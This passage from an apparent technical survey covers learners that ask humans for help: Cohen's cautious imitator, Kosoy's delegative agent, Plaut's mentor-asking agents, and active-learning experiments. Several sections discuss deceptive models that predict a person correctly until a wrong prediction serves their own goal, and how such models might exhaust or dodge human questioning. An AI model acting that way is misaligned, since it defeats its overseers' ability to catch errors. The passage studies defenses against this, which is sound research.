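and *W*(*x*) is the number that gives *x* when multiplied by *e* to its own power. As *p* goes to zero, so does this limit, but only about as fast as 1/(log 1/*p*)³. The theorem needs no list of bad events and no upper limit on the harm they do. It does require the environment and the demonstrator to respond in the same way whoever chose the action. A client who leaves on learning that a program picks the restaurants would violate this condition.

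### A travel agency with three clients

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agency with three clients. When a client wants a restaurant, an employee specifies whether it should have each of four features, such as a Michelin star or many vegetarian dishes. The employee includes each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. With three clients and four features, there are 12 unknown probabilities and therefore 3¹² = 531,441 possible models of the employee.

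A client leaves once the recommendations are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the right ones. A client who always wants a restaurant with a star therefore leaves after one recommendation without a star.

With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the employee about 487 times per 32,768-step run, averaged over 20 runs, and lost no clients. Most steps had no restaurant request. Clients made roughly 12,300 requests per run, so the employee handled about 4% of them.

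The imitator stayed cautious long after one of its models had become much more plausible than the others. In one run, after 1,000 steps, the leading model gave a certain combination of features a 22% probability for the second client. A rival model, about four million times less plausible, gave it 11%. The rival's plausibility was still far above the threshold, so the imitator chose that combination on its own only 11% of the time.

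The theorem on questions allows vastly more than 487. There are 17 possible actions, which are the 16 combinations of features and doing nothing. If all the models start out equally plausible, *w* is 1/531,441 and the bound is

17 × 10⁴² × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2.2 × 10⁵⁰.

Each step adds at most 1 to the sum of cubes, so after 32,768 steps the sum can't exceed 32,768 even if the imitator asks every time. The theorem wouldn't limit how often the imitator asks until more than 10⁵⁰ steps had passed. A computer taking a billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have taken about 4 × 10²⁶ steps by now.

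Much of the bound's size comes from the tiny α, which lowers the chance of ever dropping the true model to about five in a billion. Accepting a 1% chance would allow α = 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, but the bound would still be about 3 × 10³¹. Because α has to be below *w*, the bound grows at least as fast as 1/*w*⁴, so doubling the number of equally plausible models multiplies it by at least 16. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and don't know whether a better rate is possible.

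The third theorem is just as weak here. It limits the chance of an event during the 32,768 steps only if the event's probability under the employee is below about 10^(−2.7 × 10¹⁹). The simpler property of the lowest-probability rule is more useful. If a client always wants a restaurant with a star, the true model gives zero probability to any restaurant without one, so the imitator can't choose such a restaurant while it keeps that model.

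Letting the demonstrator act alone for a while could raise *w* before the imitator takes over. If each choice halves the plausibility of the wrong models relative to the true one, about 19 choices would make the true model as plausible as its 531,440 rivals combined. This works badly if each wrong model errs only once, at a different moment, because each choice then rules out only one model. Researchers dispute how large the constants would be for realistic models.

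### Models with goals of their own

The imitator was partly a response to the worry that a model complicated enough to predict a person might contain an optimizer with its own goal. Such a model could predict the person correctly until a wrong prediction would serve that goal. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which announced the result, proposes asking for help whenever plausible models disagree about probabilities. If the imitator still counts the true model as plausible, a wrong prediction creates a disagreement, and the imitator can't take an action that only the deceptive model favours.

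*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies the same caution to agents that maximize reward. Engineers often penalize such an agent for departing from a base policy that imitates people. If that base policy is an ordinary Bayesian imitator, it gives some probability to strange actions it can't rule out, and a strong optimizer can exploit this. With a small enough α, staying close to the cautious imitator constrains the agent at least as much as staying close to the demonstrator would. The agent also needs the option of refusing to choose, because the cautious imitator's probabilities don't add up to 1.

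### Asking about unfamiliar situations

The imitator has to calculate the plausibility of every model, which is impractical when there are many complicated models. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces this calculation with an assumption about similar situations. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never observes these chances, but its goal is to keep their product close to the mentor's. Low average risk is not enough, because an agent with a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 10,000 steps.

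They call their assumption *local generalization*. Suppose *n* numbers describe each situation *x*, the mentor would take action *m*(*x*) there, and μ(*x*, *a*) is the chance that action *a* avoids catastrophe. For any other situation *x*′,

|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L*‖*x* − *x*′‖,

where *L* is a fixed number. If the mentor takes the road when the flower bed is 40 cm from the path, taking the road at 41 cm should be almost as safe as whatever the mentor would do there.

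Local generalization alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues divide a line of situations into many short sections, each with its own safe action, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. Because the sections are short, the wrong action in any one is only slightly risky, but the risks add up.

Suppose there are a million sections, *L* is 1, and the agent asks 100,000 questions in 100 million steps. It never asks about at least 90% of the sections, so it guesses wrong about 45 million times. Each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of one in four million, so the agent has about a one in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, which the mentor would certainly have avoided. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every agent whose rate of asking falls to zero eventually does this badly.

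They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too flexible. One version of this condition requires the class to have a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. This version also requires the situations to come from distributions that aren't too concentrated. The class in the example with separate sections is too flexible, because any combination of safe actions is possible and the number of sections can grow without limit.

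The algorithm has two parts. The first gives each policy in the class a weight and asks the mentor at random times. It lowers the weights of policies that predicted the mentor's answer wrongly, which limits how many mistakes the agent makes. The second part checks whether the mentor, when asked earlier about a similar situation, took the action the agent is considering. If there is no such situation within a set distance, the agent asks, so each remaining mistake adds only a small risk.

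Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to agents whose actions affect which situations they meet later and that also need to earn a high reward. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned alone from the same starting point, so if an early mistake permanently limits what the agent can earn, all the reward it later misses counts as part of its shortfall. Over time, the agent's average shortfall and its rate of asking both go to zero, even with infinitely many possible situations and no resets.

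The number of questions in *T* steps grows roughly as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2) in the 2024 paper and (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2) in the 2025 paper. The numbers below are for a million steps and leave out constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing a situation | Questions, 2024 bound | Questions, 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 |
| 100 | 966,000 | 934,000 |

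With ten numbers per situation, the 2025 bound falls to one question in ten steps only after 10²² steps. The bound also omits constants that can make this much worse, including the distance between the most different situations raised to the power *n*. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear" when *n* is large, and they don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. They expect an initial set of recorded examples to help a great deal, since their agent currently has to learn everything by asking.

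*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has nobody to ask and can only follow an existing policy or do nothing. Doing nothing is always safe, but the agent learns nothing from it. The policy works in familiar situations, and its reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar, but there is no limit to how much it can lose.

An agent that always tries the policy on its first step can have an infinite expected loss if extreme situations are common enough. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no agent can guarantee that its average regret goes to zero. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm therefore experiments only within a trusted region around the familiar situations. For any fixed distribution of situations, its average regret goes to zero, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

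### Delegating to an adviser who avoids traps

Copying a mentor limits an agent to roughly the mentor's performance. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) showed how an agent can do better than the mentor it asks. The main obstacle is a *trap*, a state that permanently lowers what the agent can achieve.

In Kosoy's example, one action earns a reward of 1 at every step, while the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. A second environment swaps the two actions. No agent can do well in both without help, because the only way to find out which action is bad is to take it.

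Kosoy's agent has a finite list of *N* hypotheses, each describing both the environment and how an adviser behaves in it. The adviser must never enter a trap, and in every state it must have a probability above some ε of taking an action that is best in the long run. An adviser can meet these conditions and still be quite poor. If ε = 0.05, it needs to take such an action only slightly more than one time in twenty.

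The agent discards hypotheses whose plausibility falls below a threshold η. From time to time, it draws one of the remaining hypotheses at random, weighted by plausibility, and plans the best policy under it. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the adviser some chance of taking that action. If so, the action can't lead into a trap, and the agent takes it. If not, the agent delegates, letting the adviser act while it watches.

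The imitator uses the lowest probability that its models give an action as a limit on how often to take it, whereas Kosoy's agent only needs that probability to be above zero. If the adviser takes the best action one time in ten, the imitator learns to do the same, while Kosoy's agent can take it every time.

Every delegation gives the agent some information. When it delegates because of a planned action, the hypothesis behind the plan predicts that the adviser takes this action with a probability above ε. At least one other hypothesis predicts that the adviser never takes it. Both have a plausibility of at least η, so the expected information gain is at least proportional to ηε. The agent starts with ln *N* units of uncertainty, and the expected number of delegations is therefore at most a constant times

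ln *N* / (ηε).

This number doesn't grow with time, but it can be large. The chance of discarding the true hypothesis can be as high as about η*N*. With 1,000 hypotheses, keeping that chance below 1% requires η = 0.00001. If ε is 0.05, the limit is about 14 million delegations, before multiplying by the constant.

An agent that plans further ahead has more to lose from discarding the truth, so Kosoy lowers η as the planning horizon grows. The horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps if the agent values each step's reward at γ times the previous one's. The number of delegations grows as the fourth root of the horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times longer requires about ten times as many delegations. Total regret grows as the horizon to the power 3/4, so regret per step shrinks.

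The result applies only when there are finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent with finitely many states can eventually ask about every one, while a real agent will probably never see exactly the same state twice.

### Comparing the assumptions

| | Imitator | Agent with a mentor (2025) | Delegating agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hypothesis | On a list of models of the demonstrator | Mentor's policy is in a known, limited class | On a finite list covering environment and adviser |
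| Similar situations | No assumption | The mentor's action carries over | No assumption |
| Traps | As safe as the demonstrator, within the bound | Nearly as safe as the mentor | The adviser never enters one |
| Person's skill | Any | Any | Sometimes acts optimally |
| Growth of questions | At most *t*^(2/3) | About *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) | Fourth root of the planning horizon |

The growth rates leave out constants, which matter more than the exponents in any run of realistic length.

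All three guarantees assume realizability, and the imitator depends on it completely. Suppose one of the travel agency's clients wants vegetarian dishes every Friday and on no other day. None of the 531,441 models includes days of the week, so the imitator will settle on the one that gives vegetarian dishes a probability of 1/3, the closest available to one day in seven. The models it keeps will agree with one another, so it will stop asking, even though it gets two Fridays out of three wrong. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that a model close to the true one would keep bad events unlikely, but they haven't proved this.

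A broader list makes realizability more likely but lowers *w*. Cohen and colleagues suggest including every program that runs in linear time and giving each an initial plausibility that halves with every extra bit of length. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* adds that the imitator can be larger than the demonstrator it models, so the list can include the true model.

But suppose the shortest accurate program for a person is only 100 bits long, about the size of a 12-letter word stored as text. Then *w* is about 10⁻³⁰. With two actions and a 1% chance of dropping the true model, the bound on the sum of cubes is about 10¹²⁸.

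The agent with a mentor has some protection if its class of policies is wrong. It acts without asking only when the mentor took the same action in a nearby situation, so each mistake adds little risk. With one dimension, *L* = 1 and a million steps, the distance threshold is 0.001, and each mistake adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. But without realizability, nothing limits the number of mistakes, and a thousand could make a catastrophe more likely than not.

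This protection also depends on measuring distance correctly. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on X-rays, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a suitable measure would have to place them far apart. The agent needs the exact distance to the nearest relevant question, but no other distances. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. If an agent compares photographs pixel by pixel, a cheerful doll may be very close to a cheerful person, so the agent will treat the doll as familiar and not ask.

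## Whether the number of questions stays affordable for very capable systems

A more capable system can consider more hypotheses, including more complicated ones, so the true hypothesis tends to start with a smaller share of the plausibility. The proven limit on the imitator's questions rises steeply as that share falls. Michael Cohen and his colleagues announced their result in 2021 in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. In the comments, Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy debated with Cohen how many questions such a learner would really need.

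### A case where every decision needs a question

Christiano started with a hard case in which there are *N* equally plausible hypotheses about a person, and only one is true. The system has to make *N* decisions, any of which could be catastrophic. For one decision, all the false hypotheses imply the same catastrophic action. For each of the others, only one false hypothesis gives a wrong answer, a different one each time.

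With 1,000 hypotheses, the first decision splits them 999 to one. Each later decision also sets one hypothesis against the rest, though the majority shrinks as answers refute hypotheses. The majority is right at 999 of the decisions and catastrophically wrong at one. The system can't identify that decision in advance, so it has to ask every time until it comes up, which may take 1,000 questions. The number of questions grows in proportion to *N*, which is one divided by the true hypothesis's initial plausibility.

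For a realistic model of a person, Christiano guessed that this plausibility is below 2 to the power −10¹⁴. The number of questions would then have about 30 trillion digits. Learning theorists usually hope for a number that grows only with the logarithm of one over the plausibility, which here would be about 100 trillion questions.

The hard case is an extreme example of a general limit. *Reliable Active Apprenticeship Learning* (Hanneke, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves upper and lower bounds on the number of questions a reliable imitator needs to ask when the expert sometimes answers wrongly. The bounds depend on the *eluder dimension*, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of inputs where the earlier answers never determine the next one. This dimension is about *d* for linear rules with *d* weights and exact answers, and about *N* in Christiano's case.

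### What ordinary observations rule out

Cohen agreed that no learner could ask fewer questions in this case, and said the limit he had proved was even higher. But he thought the case was preposterously unrealistic. He expected that if the system's first observation were the paragraph he was writing, at least half of the hypotheses initially more plausible than the truth would have predicted something else.

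As long as each observation rules out about half of the remaining rival hypotheses, the number of observations needed grows only logarithmically with the initial number of hypotheses. The system can also get many of these observations from records of what people have written and done, without asking anyone.

Christiano accepted that the number of questions would grow logarithmically for a while, but argued that logarithmic growth couldn't continue if some hypotheses are deceptive, like the models with goals of their own described earlier. A competent deceptive hypothesis errs so rarely that ordinary data don't refute it. These harmful hypotheses remain after the system has eliminated the clumsier ones, and each could err at a different moment. Cohen estimated that the number of further questions would depend on the total plausibility of the harmful hypotheses divided by the plausibility of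 the true one. He didn't think growth in proportion to this ratio would be very bad.

### Kosoy's algorithm

Kosoy sketched an algorithm that shows the role of this ratio. The sketch assumes that each hypothesis predicts one definite action, 0 or 1, at every decision. The harmful hypotheses have a total initial plausibility of at most ε, and the true one has at least δ. The system starts by discarding every hypothesis whose plausibility is below δ.

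At each decision, the system considers only hypotheses that have made no mistakes so far. Let *p*₀ be the total initial plausibility of the remaining hypotheses that predict action 0, and *p*₁ the total for those that predict action 1. The system then follows three rules.

- It takes action 0 if *p*₀ > *p*₁ + ε, or if *p*₁ = 0.
- It takes action 1 if *p*₁ > *p*₀ + ε, or if *p*₀ = 0.
- Otherwise it asks the person.

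Cohen explained why this is safe if Kosoy's assumptions hold. Removing all the harmful hypotheses would change the lead by at most ε, so an action that leads by more than ε would still rank first without them.

The number of questions has two parts. While the remaining plausibility is much greater than ε, the system asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer refutes about half of what remains. After about log₂(1/ε) questions, only about ε is left. No lead can then exceed ε, so the system asks at every disagreement, just as it would under the most cautious rule. But each remaining hypothesis has a plausibility of at least δ, so there are at most about ε/δ of them, and each question refutes at least one. The total is about

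log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ.

If ε is 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million) and δ is 2⁻³⁰ (about one in a billion), the system asks roughly 20 + 1,024 = 1,044 questions. If the number of questions grew in proportion to one over the true hypothesis's plausibility, it would be about a billion.

The algorithm relies on harmful hypotheses being rare to reduce the number of questions, so it doesn't help in Christiano's hard case, where nearly all the plausibility belongs to harmful hypotheses. In that case, ε is close to 1 and δ is 1/*N*, so ε/δ is about *N*.

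The algorithm can also make ordinary mistakes, because a majority of harmless hypotheses can outvote the true one. Kosoy assumed that such mistakes are safe. She found this plausible but wanted a formal justification. In another comment, she pointed out that a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a different harmless hypothesis.

Christiano agreed that the algorithm settles how many questions are needed when the system is Bayesian and the person acts predictably. If the person acts partly at random, a harmful hypothesis can have slightly shifted probabilities instead of an outright error. He expected the number of questions to grow as (ε/δ)² in that case, which would mean about a million in the example.

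He also warned that efficient learning methods will probably run one hypothesis most of the time, so running every hypothesis could multiply the computation by about ε/δ. Kosoy thought an efficient method could probably consider several plausible hypotheses, and suggested ideas such as training a population of networks, but said she was nowhere near a solution.

The other problem is that stopping to wait for an answer may be unsafe, especially if many systems stop at once. Kosoy suggested starting with a single AI project that would research how to organize the world, rather than with a world that already depends on trillions of robots.

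### How large the ratio could be

Christiano's main concern was that ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. A ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ would mean about 10³⁰ questions. If all eight billion people answered one question every second, they would need about five trillion years.

A small difference in length between two hypotheses could produce such a ratio. If a hypothesis's initial plausibility halves with every extra bit needed to write it down, a harmful hypothesis that is 100 bits shorter than the true one starts out 2¹⁰⁰ times as plausible. Christiano considered models a trillion bits long, for which 100 bits is one part in ten billion. He would be surprised if the shortest harmful and honest models were always that close in length.

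Cohen expected the honest model to be shorter because a harmful model has to work out what the person would do and also decide when to give a false prediction. Christiano replied that part of a program, written out on its own, can be longer than the whole program, just as a compressed file is shorter than the text it unpacks into. For example, a short program could describe a simple universe in which intelligent agents arise and work out how to predict people.

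Cohen also argued that the number of harmful hypotheses matters more than their plausibility. Even if a single harmful hypothesis is a thousand times as plausible as the truth, the answer to one question at the right moment refutes it. Christiano replied, and Cohen accepted, that if a harmful model is 100 bits shorter than the true one, there are about 2¹⁰⁰ ways to pad it with meaningless bits, and each padded version would be at least as plausible as the truth.

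Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about whether harmful hypotheses would make their errors at different times. If many err at the same moment, one question can refute them all. Cohen thought they would likely err together, because some moments offer much more influence than others and no single hypothesis benefits from helping to use up the questions people are willing to answer. Christiano countered with an example of two billion competent harmful models and a system that can ask only a billion questions. At least one of the two billion best opportunities would then have no more than a 50% chance of leading to a question, and a competent model would use it.

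Cohen replied that the system doesn't choose in advance when to ask. Any error by a sufficiently plausible model triggers a question, so on this view harmful models can only take up people's time. He also cared about the long-run share of decisions that lead to questions, rather than the total number of questions. A billion questions would be manageable for a system that makes a trillion decisions and has enough people to answer them.

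Kosoy first answered the worry about ε/δ by arguing that a very large ratio would be evidence that we live in a hostile simulation, in which case we would have worse problems than AI risk. Christiano objected that the shortest good predictor might work by reasoning about which parts of reality matter most for its predictions, and that this wouldn't mean reality works that way.

She later withdrew this answer. A hypothesis about the whole world has to describe both the laws of physics and the *bridge rules*, which specify where in that world the system's data come from. Hostile simulators would deliberately pick a system worth attacking, which explains the system's location and so greatly shortens the bridge rules. This can make the simulation hypothesis more plausible to the system without giving people any reason to believe it.

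Kosoy then proposed a different prior, which gives every hypothesis a large allowance for complicated bridge rules, so that shorter bridge rules give a harmful hypothesis no advantage. Christiano worried that this prior would have other flaws and that an attacker would need only one. Kosoy was more optimistic, because most flaws would affect ε and δ similarly. Attackers in the universes that a biased prior favours would tend to share its bias, so they would target universes like their own instead of ours.

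Cohen and Hutter (2025) continue the disagreement in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, rejecting six arguments that advanced imitation learners could cause human extinction, including one that Christiano made in 2016. If harmful hypotheses are as implausible as Cohen expects, the logarithm is the larger part of Kosoy's total. But nobody in the 2021 exchange had a way to measure ε or δ, so the number of questions could be 20 or 10³⁰.

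### One answer for 100,000 predictions

Kosoy's algorithm needs to know what each hypothesis predicts, but a trained neural network may produce only a single prediction, with no list of the hypotheses behind it. Christiano had posed this problem earlier, in *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*. In his example, a system answers 100,000 questions each day by predicting what a person would say, and the person has time to answer only one. A day goes badly if any prediction is unacceptable. The system has to choose which question to ask the person to minimize the number of bad days.

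Christiano measured predictions by *log loss*, which is −log₂ of the probability given to the correct answer. He assumed that some good-enough predictor exists, and that over any sequence of questions the system's total log loss is at most 10 bits higher than that predictor's. He also assumed that a day goes well if the system's expected log loss for the whole day is within one bit of the good-enough predictor's.

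On a bad day, the system is therefore at least one bit worse across its 100,000 predictions. A question picked at random reveals only 1/100,000 of a bit of this on average. Since the total revealed can't exceed 10 bits, there may be up to a million bad days, or more than 2,700 years.

Christiano doubted that any method could guarantee fewer than about 1,000 questions. Ten bits correspond to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally plausible hypotheses, and if each makes one mistake that no other makes, a day's answer may rule out only one hypothesis. He would have been happy with any limit that doesn't grow with the number of daily predictions.

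Suppose a system has an explicit list of hypotheses, and at least one in a thousand of them, weighted by plausibility, is good enough. If it asks each day about the prediction they disagree on most, there will be at most 1,000 bad days. An opaque predictor could instead forecast which questions it will answer badly. But a high log loss may only mean that the person answers at random, in which case no predictor could do better. The useful questions are those where a good-enough predictor would do better, and Christiano saw no clear way to find them.

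A companion post, *active learning for opaque predictors*, gives an example of a predictor that assigns equal probability to the intended model of its surroundings and to a hostile simulation. The two disagree only in a few carefully chosen situations, but an answer in any one of them would rule out the simulation. If five of each day's 100,000 questions were such situations, picking one question a day at random would take about 55 years on average to find one.

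In a harder version, the answers depend on further predictions that the system may never make. Suppose a person wants to know how many prime numbers have 100 binary digits. To find out, the person asks the system how many begin with each pair of digits. The system answers by predicting what a person would say after asking about the next digit, and so on. With up to 100 digits, there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ possible questions. If the system predicts that it would answer one of them badly, that error can make the original answer wrong too.

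Jessica Taylor, the lead author of the 2016 research agenda, saw a danger in always asking about the largest disagreement. A hostile predictor could make the system ask a person a strange and possibly harmful question by disagreeing about it. In Taylor's refinement, the system takes questions in the order they arrive. If the predictors with good records disagree significantly, it asks the person, gives the person's answer and updates the records. Otherwise it gives the answer they agree on. A hostile predictor can then act only when a suitable question comes up naturally. Taylor hoped to prove that the number of questions grows not much faster than the number of predictors.

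This system may have to pause at a bad moment to ask a question. As a partial solution, Taylor suggested that it forecast future questions and ask early about the ones its predictors disagree on. The search for these questions would have to be fairly weak, so that a predictor couldn't use it to insert a harmful question.

For the harder version, Taylor described a way to trace a disagreement down from the original question. If the predictors disagree about the answer, the system checks whether they also disagree about how a person would break up the question. If they agree on that, it compares their answers to the smaller questions and repeats the process wherever they differ. Searching a hundred levels this way takes a few hundred comparisons instead of 10³⁰, but it finds only disagreements that affect the original answer. It also requires separate predictors to compare, so it doesn't solve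 the problem for a single opaque network.

### What a better model of people can save

Greater capability could also reduce the number of questions. In the earlier example with a thousand features, if the system could rank the features by how much people are likely to care about them, it could ask about brains on the first day.

Soares imagined marking one part of the system's world-model as the model of its operator and writing explicit rules for extracting preferences from it. Programmers then wouldn't need to compose exactly the right training set. But the rules would have to keep working as the system replaced a simple model of a person with a model of a body made of cells and atoms. The system would also have to look beyond what seems to satisfy the operator, because an operator whose friend is in danger might be content with a false report that the friend is safe.

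Knowledge about people mainly reduces the number of questions in the logarithmic part of Kosoy's formula. It makes hypotheses about wind implausible, but a harmful hypothesis that predicts people well can contain the same knowledge. Experiments with trained networks are also relevant mainly to the logarithmic part, since they involve ordinary ambiguity.

Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, tested networks on ambiguity like that in the tank fable. In one task, a network had to tell land birds from water birds, but 95% of the training pictures showed the bird against a matching background. Only about 15 of 300 randomly chosen pictures would show whether the label depends on the bird or the background. Starting from a small labelled set, the network repeatedly requested labels for the pictures it was least sure about.

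A *pretrained* network, which had already learned from a large general collection of images, requested labels for the mismatched pictures far more often than random selection did. It matched the accuracy of random selection with a fifth as many labels. With the same number of labels, its accuracy was 11 percentage points higher overall and 25 points higher on the mismatched pictures.

Random selection needed only 1.3 to 1.8 times as many labels on the three other main datasets, which covered wildlife photographs, product reviews and pictures that might contain people. Choosing questions did not help networks without pretraining, and sometimes made their results worse. Tamkin and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could separate birds and backgrounds much more easily using the pretrained network's internal representation, which may explain why pretraining made a difference.

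Some evidence suggested that broader knowledge helps. On the wildlife photographs, choosing questions worked better than asking random ones for networks pretrained on a larger collection, but not for a network pretrained on a smaller one. However, a deeper network trained on the same large collection showed no extra benefit. In preliminary tests on tumour images and satellite photographs, which were unlike the pretraining data, choosing questions was no better than picking them at random. The network could also request labels only for the pictures it was given, so if every bird in them had appeared against a matching background, it would have had no useful question to ask.

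### Mixed results from 2025 and 2026

Choosing questions carefully may help less with newer language models because of their strong prior knowledge. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) studied *direct preference optimization*, which trains a language model directly on judgments about which of two answers is better. In models of up to seven billion parameters, choosing which comparisons to label worked little or no better than picking them at random. The paper attributes this to the models' strong priors and the variety of answers they already produce. It tested only one method of choosing, and much larger models could behave differently.

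This result is compatible with the bird experiment. Tamkin and colleagues also varied the share of matching backgrounds, and the advantage of choosing questions grew steadily as that share rose from 50% to 95%. Choosing adds little when useful examples are common, because a random sample already contains plenty of them, but random questions mostly miss useful examples that are rare. An average score on ordinary requests could therefore show almost no benefit even if choosing questions helps a great deal with rare cases.

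Choosing which examples to train on clearly reduced the number needed in other recent experiments, reported in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025). A small model learned from examples produced by a larger one, and random selection needed 33% to 100% more examples than the best selection methods. Picking examples that the small model was unsure about worked well, while two more elaborate methods that also selected for variety did little better than random selection. Because the examples came from a model rather than people, the experiments didn't measure how much human effort such methods could save.

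*Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, 2025) reports a larger reduction in questions for simulated robots that ask an expert only in unfamiliar states. The method matched or exceeded the expert's reward with up to 96% fewer questions than DAgger, a standard imitation method that asks the expert to label the states the learner visits. It asked up to 65% fewer questions than earlier methods that also choose when to ask.

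The largest reported gain comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained Gemma language models on choices between answers, using a network that represents its own uncertainty about the reward to guide exploration. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the models did as well as models trained by a standard method on 200,000. Part of the gain came from other changes, such as updating the models as each batch of choices arrived. The researchers extrapolate that a million labels would work as well as a billion under the standard method.

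A company could afford 20,000 labels, but providing them would still be a lot of work for a few people who know what the system is for. At thirty labels an afternoon, one person would need about 670 afternoons. A million labels would take that person more than 33,000 afternoons.

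## Answers about features and rules that settle many cases at once

A label settles one case and affects others only through the hypotheses it rules out. People can often say something broader, such as "The weather doesn't matter." This rules out every hypothesis in which wind, rain or sunlight changes the answer, which might otherwise take hundreds of labels.

In the earlier example with 1,000 weights, 100 exact scores left 900 directions open, and consistent hypotheses disagreed about almost every new input. Suppose a person now says, correctly, that 950 of the features are irrelevant. The 100 scores already determine the 50 remaining weights, so this one answer settles all 900 open directions, whereas another score would have settled only one. The system can now score any new input without asking again.

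Getting such an answer can take many questions. There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 features out of 1,000, so a system with no information about which 50 matter needs at least 283 yes-or-no answers to identify them. Asking about the features one at a time could take more questions than the 900 scores this method was meant to replace. The method saves questions only if people can dismiss many features in one sentence, and for that the features must form groups that people have words for.

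The answer may also be wrong. Fifty of the scores are enough to determine 50 weights, so the other 50 serve as a check. If the person wrongly excluded a feature that varied in the training data, almost certainly no set of 50 weights will fit all 100 exact scores, so the system can tell that something is wrong. If the scores are noisy, the system may mistake the misfit for noise.

If the excluded feature never varied in training, leaving it out causes no misfit with the training data. Suppose the feature is having a brain, and it matters as much as each of the other 50 features. All the surviving hypotheses give it a weight of zero, so they agree about every new input. Once some inputs have brains and others don't, the system still never asks, and it is wrong about whether people approve of an input roughly 4.5% of the time.

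### Asking for the reason behind a choice

A person who compares two options can also say why one is better. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) tested this in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* with a simulated car whose driving style depended on seven features, such as its speed and distance from other cars. Participants watched two drives, chose one, and named the feature most responsible for their choice. Choosing between two drives gives at most one bit of information, and naming one of seven features can add up to 2.8 bits.

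The system treats the named feature as evidence about the weights. If *w*ᵢ is the weight on feature *i* and Δᵢ is the difference between the drives on that feature, the probability that a person names feature *i* is proportional to

exp(β *w*ᵢ |Δᵢ|),

where β measures how reliably people answer. Suppose one drive is better by one unit of distance from other cars and two units of lane-keeping. One hypothesis gives these features weights of 3 and 0.5, and the other gives them 0.5 and 3. Both predict that the person will choose the same drive, so the choice reveals almost nothing. But with β = 1, a person who names distance makes the first hypothesis about 200 times more plausible relative to the second.

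Ten students then each answered 20 questions with reasons and 20 without. In new traffic situations, they preferred the car trained with reasons 74% of the time. Each question with a reason required two answers instead of one, so the comparison favours reasons if we care about effort. However, an earlier pilot suggested that people also compared drives more accurately when they had to give a reason, possibly in part because the system picked drives that differed in only a few features.

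In simulation, letting people answer "I don't know" to the question about features improved learning. Surprisingly, learning got much worse when the system predicted these answers and accounted for them when choosing its questions. The method also requires features that people can understand, and people often can't understand the internal variables of a neural network.

The idea is older than these experiments. *Let Me At Least Learn What You Really Like* (2020) distinguishes asking for a document's label from asking whether a feature strongly indicates a label. According to *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022), related work goes back to 1990, and Poulis and Dasgupta analysed a formal version in 2017. Suppose a single word determines whether an article is about ice hockey, and a person gives the label "hockey" to an article containing 100 different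 words. Any of those words could be the deciding one, and the system would need about seven more well-chosen labels to find it. If the person also points to "puck", the system needs no more labels.

### Explaining an exception

A person can also explain a mistake. In *discriminative feature feedback*, a method that Dasgupta and colleagues introduced in 2018, the learner justifies each prediction with an earlier example. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) gives the example of a learner that calls an animal a zebra and points to a zebra it has seen before. The teacher replies that the animal is a horse because, unlike the zebra, it has no stripes. The learner can now add stripes to its rule for zebras, which also corrects its answers about other animals without stripes.

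Bar Oz and colleagues analyse rules made up of *R* groups of examples, where membership in each group requires at most *M* features. The best learner makes at most *RM* mistakes. With ten groups and five features each, that is at most 50 mistakes, whether the examples have a hundred features or a million. Bar Oz and colleagues also construct a problem in which a learner that receives these explanations makes at most one mistake, while there is no limit on the number of mistakes for a learner that receives only labels.

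Those limits assume a teacher who never errs. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) allows for an imperfect teacher and proves limits that still don't depend on the number of features, but only for one structure of groups. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that for some problems that are easy with a perfect teacher, no learner can guarantee that the damage from occasional bad explanations averages out over time.

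### Reasons in ordinary language

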